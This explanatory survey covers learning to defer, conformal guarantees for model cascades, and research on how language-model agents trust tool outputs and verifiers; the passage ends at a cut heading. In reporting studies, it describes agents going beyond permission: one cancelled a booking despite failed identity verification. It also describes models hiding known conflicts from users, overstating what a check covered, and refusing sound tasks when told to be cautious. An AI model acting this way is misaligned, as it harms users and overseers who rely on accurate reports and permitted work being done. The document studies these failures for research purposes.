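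### How a loss can miss a perfect rule

The result about unlimited data is called Bayes-consistency. A loss is Bayes-consistent if, for a completely flexible model, making the loss as small as possible also makes the system's errors as rare as possible. Real models are less flexible, so realizable H-consistency applies to a limited class of models, H, such as all straight lines. A loss has this property if, whenever some rule in the class makes no errors, minimising the loss within that class also leads to a rule with no errors.

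The 2020 loss has the first property but not the second. We can see why by comparing the outputs of two networks on an X-ray that shows pneumonia and that the radiologist reads correctly.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Share on pneumonia (right) | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Share on healthy (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Share on handing over | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 2020 loss | 4.63 | 2.41 |
| 2023 loss | 0.02 | 1.02 |

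Network B has the lower 2020 loss, even though it answers wrongly and network A answers correctly. The loss penalises A for assigning so little of its output to handing over, although the case needed no handover. A completely flexible network would avoid this problem by splitting its output evenly between pneumonia and handing over. A limited network may be unable to do this without getting other cases wrong, so the rule with the lowest total loss can make errors.

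In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed data on which a linear classifier and a linear handover rule together make no errors. Every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. Their replacement, the 2023 loss in the table, is −2 ln(q(y) + [m = y] × q(defer)). When m = y, it adds q(y) and q(defer) before taking the logarithm, so the split between them no longer affects the loss.

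They also proved that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate clearly below one half, unless two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are the same. So although the 2023 loss has its minimum in the right place, training may not reach it.

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is and described a family of losses with both properties. Some of these also have an H-consistency bound, which limits how far the system's error rate can be from the best achievable, given how far the loss is from its minimum. Such a bound guarantees finding a perfect rule, if one exists, in ordinary classification but not in learning to defer, where the bound and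 the guarantee need separate proofs.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the results to several experts and to models that are already trained, although they need extra assumptions when there are more than two fixed models. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) covers systems in which the router and all the models are trained together. When a router picks one of T models and there are K possible answers, the system's excess error and cost is at most T × (K − 1) times the excess loss. With three models and four answers, the factor is 9, so getting within 0.01 of the minimum loss guarantees only that the system is within 0.09 of the best possible result.

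### Several experts and the rare specialist

With several experts, the network can have one extra output for each. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) gave the first losses for this setup with a proof of consistency. With one loss, the network divides a total of 1 among all answers and experts. An expert's chance of being right is then estimated by dividing that expert's share by the answers' total share. If two experts have 0.45 each, the answers have 0.10 in total, so the estimate for each expert is 0.45/0.10, or 450 percent. With the other loss, each expert has a separate yes-or-no output, which always stays between 0 and 1.

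*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a consistent loss can still train badly. If six of eight experts are right on a case, the first version of the loss has seven terms for that case, so the case influences training seven times as much as one in ordinary classification. Most experts tend to be right on easy cases, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of expert hardly matters.

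A later loss fixed this by rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case, but this lowers the scores of the other correct experts. A specialist that is right on a few unusual cases can fall behind early in training and never recover, which makes this loss a poor choice for a system built around narrow verifiers. Montreuil and colleagues separate the experts' outputs from the classifier's. In their comparison, this was the only method that stayed stable as they added experts, kept rare specialists in use, and beat the classifier on its own on all three real datasets.

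### Fitting only the handover rule

Many teams cannot retrain their models, so they can fit only the rule that chooses between them. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a simple way to do this. They labeled each past case 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. They then fit a small model to predict this number by least squares, and handed a case to the second model when the prediction exceeded the cost of calling it.

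Least squares estimates the average of this number, which is the second model's chance of being right minus the first's. If only the second model was right on 30 of 100 similar cases and only the first was right on 10, the average is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.20.

The small model received only the first model's class probabilities, so the second model needed to run only on images that were handed over. With the dog specialist described earlier, the fitted rule was more accurate than one based on the general model's confidence alone, especially when few images were handed over. It also learned not to hand over images from the randomly labelled classes, where neither model could do better than chance.

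The method can overfit badly. When the dog specialist's training data included 8 percent of the other images, the fitted rule did well on the cases used to fit it but failed on new ones, even though it was a small model with only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. One likely reason is that most past cases provide little evidence about which model to prefer. If exactly one model is right on 8 percent of 1,000 cases, only 80 cases favour either model.

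More data improves a fitted rule slowly. Jitkrittum and colleagues bound the rule's excess error, but halving that bound takes about 16 times as many cases, even if the small model can represent the ideal rule. Before using a fitted rule, a team should therefore compare it with a plain confidence threshold on cases not used to fit either one.

### Choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee

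Unlike these methods, conformal risk control gives a figure for how many errors the finished system will make, and it works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one. The system returns the general model's answer if the score reaches a threshold and uses a fallback otherwise. An accepted error is a wrong answer from the general model that the system returns. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of accepted errors.

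Take n held-out cases with known answers and count the accepted errors, m, at each threshold. Then use the lowest threshold at which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate. With 100 cases and α at 5 percent, the threshold may allow four accepted errors but not five.

The added 1 stands for the next case, whose right answer nobody knows. Suppose someone did know it and picked the lowest threshold that kept accepted errors to a share α of all n + 1 cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the accepted errors, so its chance of being one is at most α. The actual rule always counts the new case as an accepted error, which makes its threshold at least as strict, so the chance is still at most α.

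This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. It also requires enough cases, because the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1) even with no accepted errors. A limit of 1 percent therefore needs at least 99 cases.

The guarantee covers accepted errors as a share of all cases. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. Its accepted errors are 2 percent of all questions but 20 percent of accepted answers, and the 20 percent figure is the one that matters to a person who receives an accepted answer.

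### A guarantee for a three-model cascade

Sun and colleagues apply the idea to a cascade of three language models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. Only one model can accept a given question, so the system's total errors are the sum of the three models' accepted errors. The method divides the total error limit α among the models. It fixes the thresholds, then tests each model's share of errors on fresh cases with the same (m + 1)/(n + 1) formula. If all three models pass, the cascade is used. Otherwise, a fallback chosen in advance replaces it.

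They prove that the expected rate of accepted errors for the whole procedure is at most α, assuming that the test cases and future questions are exchangeable and that nobody changes the thresholds or limits after seeing the test results. This bound holds even if the three models tend to make the same mistakes.

This guarantee is limited in two ways. Answers from the fallback count as zero error, however many are wrong, so a cascade that always failed the test would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also averages over all possible test results. A cascade with a true error rate of 50 percent that passes by luck one time in ten adds only 5 percentage points to that average, but anyone who uses it after it passes faces a 50 percent error rate.

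The main experiments set α at 45 percent. The table compares the certified cascade with the middle model on its own, using 300 test questions each from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K and HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a passage). Costs are relative to that of an ordinary confidence-based cascade, which is set to 1.

| | Cascade: accuracy | Cascade: cost | Middle model: accuracy | Middle model: cost |
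|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three sets, although the accuracy gap on MMLU was only five questions. It was wrong on at most 31 percent of questions, well below the 45 percent limit. The cascade passed at limits as low as 35, 30 and 40 percent on the three sets. A certificate of this kind shows that a system meets a limit, but a simpler system may meet the same limit by a wider margin.

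### Learning while paying for checks

Some systems start without held-out cases and have to get the right answers from an expert, one at a time, while they are in use. A system learns nothing about the accuracy of answers it accepts unchecked. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time at some confidence level, and an expert reviews its first four answers there. There is about a 24 percent chance that all four are right. A rule based only on the observed rate would then put the model's accuracy at that level at 100 percent, and the system would stop asking the expert and never discover the mistake.

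*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level. With 50,000 expected queries and a required accuracy of 80 percent, its formula sends the first 60 answers at each level to the expert, even if all of them are right.

Chow's rule gives the required accuracy, but the penalty for a handover now grows with the expert's queue. If a longer queue raises that penalty from 20 to 40 percent of the penalty for a wrong answer, the required accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent. Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra penalty from learning grows much more slowly than the number of queries. Their proof assumes that the expert is always right and that the mix of queries stays the same.

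*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) drops the second assumption and relies on random audits. Its system chooses between cheap verifiers and can also pay for an authoritative check. It accepts an answer if the score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and uses the authoritative check if the score falls in between. It also runs that check on a small random sample of the answers it has accepted or rejected.

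Each wrong answer found in this way moves the threshold for acceptance. If the target false acceptance rate is 20 percent, a wrong answer the system accepted raises the threshold four times as far as one below the threshold lowers it, so the movements balance when the system accepts one in five wrong answers. Errors count for more when audits are rarer, so an error found by checking one in ten accepted answers counts ten times as much. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that both error rates stay close to their targets in the long run, whatever order the questions come in.

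The experiments tested two small language models as the cheap verifier, with targets of 20 percent for both kinds of error. On a stream of easy and hard competition mathematics problems, the system accepted 16.5 percent of wrong answers. An earlier adaptive method accepted 76.6 percent with one of the verifiers and 58.5 percent with the other. The new system solved 73.3 percent of the problems, compared with 67.8 and 69.8 percent for the earlier method, at a lower cost per answer. It used the cheap verifier for 55 percent of answers to easy problems and 19 percent of answers to hard ones.

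Switching between verifiers may explain only part of this improvement. The new system also counts how many of the model's five answers to a problem agree, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The authoritative check in mathematics was a language model, GPT-4o, so any wrong answer it accepted would count as right.

It can also be worth paying for a call before the general model finishes its answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when a small model should hand over partway through. At the last step, the usual comparison of the two models' chances applies. Handing over earlier saves the cost of finishing, but waiting may give a better estimate. Shaikh proves that good calibration of this estimate limits the extra cost of acting on it.

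### Where the guarantees stop

A guarantee about the average error rate can hold while one group of users fares badly. Suppose 90 percent of cases are routine and 10 percent are unusual, and the system makes accepted errors on 2 percent of the routine cases and 32 percent of the unusual ones. The overall rate is 5 percent, which meets a 5 percent limit.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would fix this, but each group then needs its own held-out cases. If 50 of 500 held-out cases are unusual, the threshold for that group can allow only one accepted error. A group with five held-out cases cannot meet a 5 percent limit at any threshold, because the error bound is 1/6 even with no accepted errors. The team also has to know which groups to separate.

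If the users in the same example change so that unusual cases grow from 10 to 40 percent of the total, accepted errors rise from 5 to 14 percent, even with the same model, verifier and threshold. The mathematics is still correct, but the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. Sun and colleagues leave such shifts, and questions that depend on earlier ones, to future work.

Replacing the model or the verifier has a similar effect, because the held-out scores and errors came from the old pair. Handover rules learned from past cases have the same weakness. As *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out, standard training assumes a fixed pool of experts. If a new version of a specialist gets different cases right, a rule trained on the old version's results can send the new version cases that it gets wrong.

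Online methods can adjust to such changes, but only while checks continue and after errors have occurred. Their guarantees are also averages, so a false acceptance rate of 20 percent over a whole stream could be 5 percent on easy questions and 35 percent on hard ones, if each kind produces half of the wrong answers.

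## Do language models give their tools the right weight?

Many agents have no handover rule or controller, so the language model itself decides how far to rely on a tool's result. In the opening example, a model kept its own answer of 18 although its code had returned 17. A model can err by adopting a wrong result or by ignoring a right one. Two studies from 2026 each found one of these errors to be common.

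### When the tool is wrong

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) drew early attention to "silent" tool errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result with no error message. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) published the fullest measurement so far in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models web search, a code executor and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that reads a document and reports back. They then changed only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer.

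For search, they used 418 factual questions and rewrote the results to support one plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. For the sub-agent, they replaced the main claim in a five-sentence summary with a false one. For the code executor, they used 300 single-step calculations and multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. The factor at most doubled or halved each number's size, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

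Each model also answered every question three times without the tool. If at least two of those answers were right, the question counted as one the model could answer alone.

| | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong result adopted, all questions | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Wrong result adopted, questions the model could answer alone | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

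The rate of harmful overrides, shown in the last row, varied widely between models. With the code executor, it was 4.7 percent for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 60.2 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, although each could solve about 93 percent of the problems alone. With search, the lowest rate was 21.3 percent. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but when given altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 without going into orbit.

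Models were less likely to adopt errors that were easy to spot. On calculations they could do alone, they adopted 51 percent of wrong results with the right sign but 16 percent of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 13 percent of wrong sums but 58 percent of wrong logarithms, which are much harder to check by eye. When the altered search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the rate of harmful overrides fell to 6.6 percent.

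Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 of the questions with four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the wrong answer in 49 to 59 percent of the runs where they saw it. On questions they had answered correctly without search, the rate was 33.3 to 40.0 percent. These figures are rough because there was only one run per question. The 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, is 14 to 55 percent.

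Another test, which used questions about long documents, produced a harmful override rate of 91.9 percent. That rate is less alarming than it looks, because many of the right answers the models gave without the document must have been guesses, and it is sensible to drop a guess after receiving a report on the text. The questions had four options, and the models were right only 40 percent of the time without the document.

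### How much trust would be right?

The same reasoning applies, more weakly, to the main results. Every tool output in the table was wrong, whereas real tools are usually right, and a model has to decide how much to trust a tool before it knows whether the output is correct.

Six of the models also ran with correct tool results. With correct search results, they answered 94.2 percent of the search questions correctly, compared with about 53 percent without search. Even if every altered search led to a wrong answer, search would still improve their accuracy as long as fewer than about 44 percent of searches were altered. With correct results from the code executor, their accuracy was 99.8 percent, compared with about 86 percent without it, so the limit for altered code results is about 14 percent.

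A model that weighed evidence well would be less likely to accept a tool's answer on questions it knows well. The models did this to some extent. The search figures imply that they adopted the wrong answer on roughly 80 percent of the questions they could not answer alone, and 56 percent of those they could. But 56 percent is high for questions where their own answer was usually right.

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that tools did the most harm when the model's own answer already had more support than the tool's evidence could be expected to provide. The paper's method, CASE, protects the model's answer in those cases. This is the earlier threshold for reversing an answer, where p is the probability that the model is right in that particular case.

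### Doubts that never reach the user

Some models detected a problem but still reported the result. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these models adopted a wrong number from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 and 96 percent of the time. That label is broad and includes remarks about rounding or formatting, but the reasoning also contained the correct value in 73 and 64 percent of these runs, which is harder to explain away. None of the smaller model's 355 final answers included a warning to the user, compared with 12 of the larger model's 173.

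The GPT models mentioned a conflict far less often, but their providers release only summaries of the reasoning, so the rates are not comparable. Across all 14 models, 4.2 percent of the final answers that adopted a wrong search or code result included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the share was 1.5 percent.

Models also tended to make more calls when the tools returned wrong results, particularly to the code executor. Rerunning the calculation did not help, because the executor applied the same factor each time, so the runs agreed on the wrong number. Printing a known number, such as 1, would have exposed the fault immediately.

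The models' internal activity contained even more information than their reasoning. In three open models, a simple classifier that read this activity just after the tool's return separated correct returns from altered ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993, though the model went on to accept both. Some of the altered returns contained very large errors, which made the task easier. Acting on this signal was difficult. When Yang and colleagues pushed the activity in the direction associated with altered returns, Qwen3-30B adopted 45 percent of wrong results, down from 58 percent, and its accuracy rose from 23 to 29 percent. The other two models had no similar gain, and a stronger push made all three less accurate even when the tool was right.

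### When the tool is right

Xu and colleagues, who reported the case of 17 and 18, found the opposite error. They studied open models that write and run Python code to solve math problems, and had a language model audit more than 32,000 solutions. In 40 to 60 percent of the solutions with a wrong final answer, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the output of its code. In more than half of those conflicts, the solving model kept to its reasoning. In at least 15 percent of the wrong answers, the code was right and the model ignored it. This was true for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

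Their remedy starts from the fact that an interpreter runs its program exactly, so the main doubt is whether the program fits the problem. It therefore scores the model's confidence in the code it wrote. When the code's result arrives, the system pauses the model and extracts the program. For each token of the program (a word, symbol or part of one), it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that position. It then combines these n probabilities into a geometric mean:

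C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is at least 0.96, the system adds a first-person sentence to the model's reasoning, expressing great confidence in the code and telling the model to believe the result. If C is lower, the added sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or rethinking the approach. The model then continues reasoning from the added sentence.

Xu and colleagues chose the geometric mean of the token probabilities, C, because a few low values pull it down further than the ordinary average. If a program has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.966, which would pass, but C is 0.957, so the system prompts the model to reconsider. The effect weakens as programs get longer. With 99 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.50, C is 0.983, and the system instructs the model to trust the result. This matters because a wrong sign,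 such as +9 for −9 in the curve problem, can be a single token.

Across eight models and five sets of mathematics problems, the method raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. For the four models with 7 billion parameters, about half of the total improvement came from one set, Minerva. The largest gain, 7.5 points for ReTool-32B, came mostly from two contests with only 30 and 40 questions.

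Any threshold between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. Accuracy fell clearly when the threshold was so low that the model was always told to trust the code, and it also fell when the model always had to rethink. The score therefore seems to help, and the benefit does not come simply from pushing models towards their tools. Xu and colleagues tested only code execution and only open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

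### Why both findings can hold

Yang and colleagues measure how often the model follows the tool when the tool returns a wrong result, whereas Xu and colleagues measure how often the tool had been right when the model's final answer was wrong.

The same model can score badly on both measures. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with a tool that is right on 900 and wrong on 100. It ignores 10 of the right results, adopts 40 of the wrong ones, and makes no other errors. It has then adopted 40 percent of the wrong results, and ignored right results account for 10 of its 50 errors, or 20 percent. Yet it ignored only about 1 percent of the right results. The 15 percent figure from the mathematics study is also a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often models ignore a correct tool.

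The models also had more reason to doubt the program's output in some tasks than in others. In the code test by Yang and colleagues, each problem was a single operation, such as a logarithm, so the program was unlikely to be wrong. When the program returned the correct result, the six models answered correctly 99.8 percent of the time, so they almost never ignored a correct result. In a competition problem, the program may solve the wrong equation or only part of the problem, so a model is sometimes right to doubt the output.

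The instructions may also explain part of the difference. The code test's prompt instructed models to use the tool to solve the problem, while one prompt in the mathematics study described code results as "only auxiliary" and allowed the model to reject them.

A further experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that whether models accept a wrong result depends heavily on the setting. Six models adopted a wrong number from the code executor on 39.4 percent of the problems they could solve alone, but on only 0.2 percent when the user supplied the same number in a message. The source of the number was not the only difference, since only the first condition involved a tool and an instruction to use it. With search, there was no such gap, and the rates were 66.7 percent for the tool and 71.1 percent for the user. The models could recalculate a number, but they could check several search results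 only against their memory.

Correcting a model's tendency to ignore correct tool results can make it more likely to trust wrong ones. The confidence score depends only on the program, so a corrupted number from the executor would not lower it, and the system would still prompt the model to trust that number.

Some benchmarks now distinguish between kinds of tool-use failure. Soni's *ToolFailBench* tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Some tasks required a value the model could not guess, and others needed no tool. The labels show whether a model never called the tool, called it but ignored the result, or made up an output. The best model handled its tools properly in 86.33 percent of cases, and models with similar overall scores often failed in different ways.

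### When only one result is wrong

In the search test by Yang and colleagues, follow-up searches also returned altered results, so a model that suspected an error could not check it by searching again. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, examined an easier case. It started with successful runs on questions that require combining several facts, replaced one essential tool output in each run with a faulty one, and let the run continue with tools that worked normally.

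Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, 87.5 percent of the judged runs still ended in the right answer. Depending on the condition, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent. Every run had been successful before it was altered, which probably made recovery more likely. Models often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually did not notice when fluent text was wrong.

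In most recoveries, the model reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence had been false. This happened in 54.8 percent of runs. The user is no worse off, but the tool's maintainers don't learn about the fault, which may mislead the next model.

Images offer another test, because a model can compare the tool's output with what it sees. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked a vision model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls to tools such as text readers and object detectors. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8 percent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9 percent. In the rest, it didn't change whether the answer was right.

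The researchers had another model label a sample of the calls to find out how much of the harm came from faulty outputs. In 309 of these calls, the tool's output was wrong and the first model's answer had been right. The first model switched to a wrong answer after reading the output in 43 of the 309, or 14 percent. This estimate is rough because two runs of the labelling disagreed on 35 percent of the calls about whether the output was correct or could be checked at all.

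A controlled experiment in the same study avoids that problem. The model received pictures that certainly contained a given object, along with a made-up detector report. When the report confirmed that the object was present, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that it was visible. When the report denied it, the average fell to 0.142. An instruction to distrust reports that contradict the image raised that average only to 0.461.

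Liu, Song and colleagues concluded that it may be safer to keep unhelpful outputs away from the model than to rely on it to discount them. They used a small classifier as a gate, which reads the conversation so far and allows or blocks each proposed tool call. The gate cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 with little effect on accuracy, although accuracy rose by 1.65 points when the gate was trained on the same kinds of task as the test. Because the gate acts before the tool runs, it can block calls that tend to be useless but can't detect a particular wrong output.

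### Prompts, labels and training

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions with six models: to compare the tool's output with the model's own knowledge, to verify a conflicting output with a substantially different check, and to disclose conflicts to the user.

| Instruction | Search: wrong results adopted | Search: accuracy with correct results | Sub-agent: wrong results adopted | Sub-agent: accuracy with correct results | Code: wrong results adopted |
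|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% |

(With the code executor, accuracy on correct results stayed close to 100 percent throughout.)

Yang and colleagues prefer the instruction to verify because it reduced adoption of wrong results without making models reject good ones. The benefit was modest. On matched questions, adoption fell by 4.0 points for both search and the sub-agent, and by 9.8 points for the code executor. Most of the code executor's improvement came from a few models. GPT-5.4-nano improved by 29 points, while Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, which adopted far fewer wrong results to begin with, did not improve. The high rate of recovery with honest tools suggests that verification might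 help more when the second check uses an independent source.

The instruction to compare also lowered accuracy less broadly than the averages imply. In search, nearly all of the loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent, while the other five models barely changed. Qwen3-30B also received the altered answer on far fewer questions under this instruction, so it had probably stopped searching for some of them.

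Whether telling a model to be cautious helps depends on how cautious it already is. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one sound and one with a defect that should make the agent stop. A strongly worded instruction to check before acting raised the share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash handled correctly from 40.1 to 62.9 percent. For Claude Opus 4.7, which already stopped more readily, the same instruction lowered the share from 59.1 to 51.2 percent because it made the model refuse many sound tasks.

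Labels on the tool's output had a smaller effect than instructions. Yang and colleagues labeled each altered search result as having high or low reliability and told the models to consider the label. Models adopted the wrong answer 74.9 percent of the time when the label was "high" and 70.3 percent when it was "low." With numerical scores of 0.95 and 0.10, the rates were 73.7 and 71.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. No label had a clear effect when the models weren't told to consider it. A model that took the score of 0.10 at face value should have disregarded most of these results. However, all results for a question carried the same label, so a model that disregarded them could rely only on its memory.

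Further training has not yet solved the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained three models to prefer responses that resist altered results, and adoption of those results fell by 1 to 5 points. Training on examples of successful resistance raised adoption in two of the three models, although chance could explain the smaller increase. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports better results for a related goal, the agent's calibration. Its training method rewards accuracy and calibration together, and the improvement carried over from a local training environment to noisy web search and to mathematics. Larger models alone may not be enough, since in *When Tools Fail* the ability to cope with tool faults improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than the ability to do basic tasks.

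### Verdicts read too broadly

In the cases so far, either the tool's output was wrong or the model ignored a correct one. A model can also go wrong by treating a correct verdict as if it covered more than the tool checked.

In one *AgentAbstain* task, an agent had to match peaks in a person's heart rate with their location and symptom records. Two location entries recorded ten minutes apart were about 7 kilometres from each other. The agent's verification tool checked only whether the times in the records matched. Gemini 3 Flash called the tool, received a pass and reported that the records were fully aligned. Every other model tested either relied on the tool in the same way or explained the gap away, for instance by suggesting that the person was in transit.

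Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the movement impossible for a pedestrian. The speed is 42 kilometres an hour, which is ordinary for a car, so the suggestion of transit could be right. But no model raised the question with the user, and the tool's verdict had no bearing on it. The tool was right about the times, but its name implied that it verified the evidence as a whole, when it tested much less.

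The same collection includes a case of the reverse error. An agent had to verify a traveller before cancelling a booking, but the verification tool returned only server errors. GPT-5 tried four times and then refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the tool and confirmed the traveller's identity from an account record. A cancellation tool that refuses to run without a valid verification would have prevented both errors.

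The agents had usually seen the warning sign before they failed. In tasks where the defect appeared only while the agent was working, 74 percent of failures came after a tool result had already revealed it. Similarly, the Qwen models' reasoning often contained the right number before they gave the wrong answer.

### What a tool should report

A tool should report what it checked along with its verdict. In the heart-rate task, the tool could have returned "the times match; locations not checked" instead of "pass". It should also distinguish a failed check from one that never ran, so that nobody mistakes a server error for a pass or a fail. This matters even if a second model reviews the answer, because an incomplete report can mislead that model too.

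Second, a tool should report its input. A code executor could return the equation it solved along with the result. If the model had typed +9 for −9, the mismatch with the question would then be visible next to the result, 81. A search tool could report the query, the collection and its date, and how many of the matching documents it read. A sub-agent could include the passage behind each claim. The sub-agents in the experiment returned summaries without any source text, so the models could check claims only against what they already knew about the document.

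A report on a tool's reliability should give both its false acceptance rate and its false rejection rate, because a single score doesn't show which kind of error the tool makes. It should also identify the cases used to measure those rates, since the rates may not hold for other cases.

Models responded so weakly to reliability labels that it may be better to have ordinary code weigh the model's answer against the tool's. A controller can calculate whether the model's answer should stand from the tool's two error rates and an estimate of how likely the model is to be right on that kind of question. If nobody has measured the error rates, the controller can't do this calculation, and a conflict between the model and the tool is a reason to run a different check or ask a person.

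## How do a verifier's blind spots become systematic errors?

So far, each verdict has decided only one case, so a wrong verdict has done harm only once. But many systems use the same verifier repeatedly, either by sampling answers until it accepts one or by training a model on its verdicts. Both methods remove the errors the verifier catches and keep the ones it misses, so the remaining errors are concentrated in its blind spots.

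### Sampling until the verifier accepts

On each attempt, a model with accuracy p gives a right answer that the verifier accepts with probability p(1 − b), and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability (1 − p)a. Otherwise the system tries again. A rejection doesn't affect the next attempt, so whenever the verifier finally accepts an answer, the probability that this answer is right is

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

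Allowing more attempts makes a system more likely to find an answer the verifier accepts, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. Suppose a verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If each attempt at a question has a 20 percent chance of being right, the system needs about four attempts on average to get an accepted answer, and that answer is right 83 percent of the time. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance, the system needs 14 or 15 attempts on average, and the accepted answer is right only 29 percent of the time.

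False acceptances now matter more than false rejections, which is the opposite of what happens when a system reverses yes-or-no answers. In the first example, raising the false acceptance rate a from 5 to 10 percent lowers the result from 83 to 71 percent, while raising the false rejection rate b from 0 to 5 percent lowers it by less than one point. If a is zero, false rejections only increase the number of attempts, provided the verifier accepts some right answers to every question.

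Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programs. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, accepted those that passed each benchmark's original unit tests, and used much larger extended test sets to determine which were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One accepted program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because their lists contained only whole numbers.

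Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. They may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if the tests miss an equal share of every model's wrong programs, because a weaker model has a smaller p. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that language-model judges miss more of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

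### Why extra attempts can do harm

The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, because the questions still open after many attempts are mostly hard ones. The chance of success on any given question stays the same from one attempt to the next.

Suppose half of the questions are like the first example, with p = 0.20, and half are like the second, with p = 0.02. Of the answers the verifier accepts on the first attempt, 71 percent are right. Of those it accepts on the tenth, only 48 percent are right, because by then it has already accepted an answer to most of the easier questions.

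If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, another attempt is worthwhile only when an answer accepted on that attempt would have a probability above L/(1 + L) of being right. The same threshold applies to a single answer. In this example, the system should stop after nine attempts when L is 1 and after three when L is 2. When L is 4, the threshold is 80 percent, and the system should not try at all because even an answer accepted on the first attempt is less likely than that to be right.

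In the HumanEval experiment, with L set to 4 and computing treated as free, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. At lower values of L, the best number varied widely. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference. The reasoning behind the limit of five applies to other systems, but the number itself won't carry over, because these are 2024 models tested on short tasks.

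### Raising the bar

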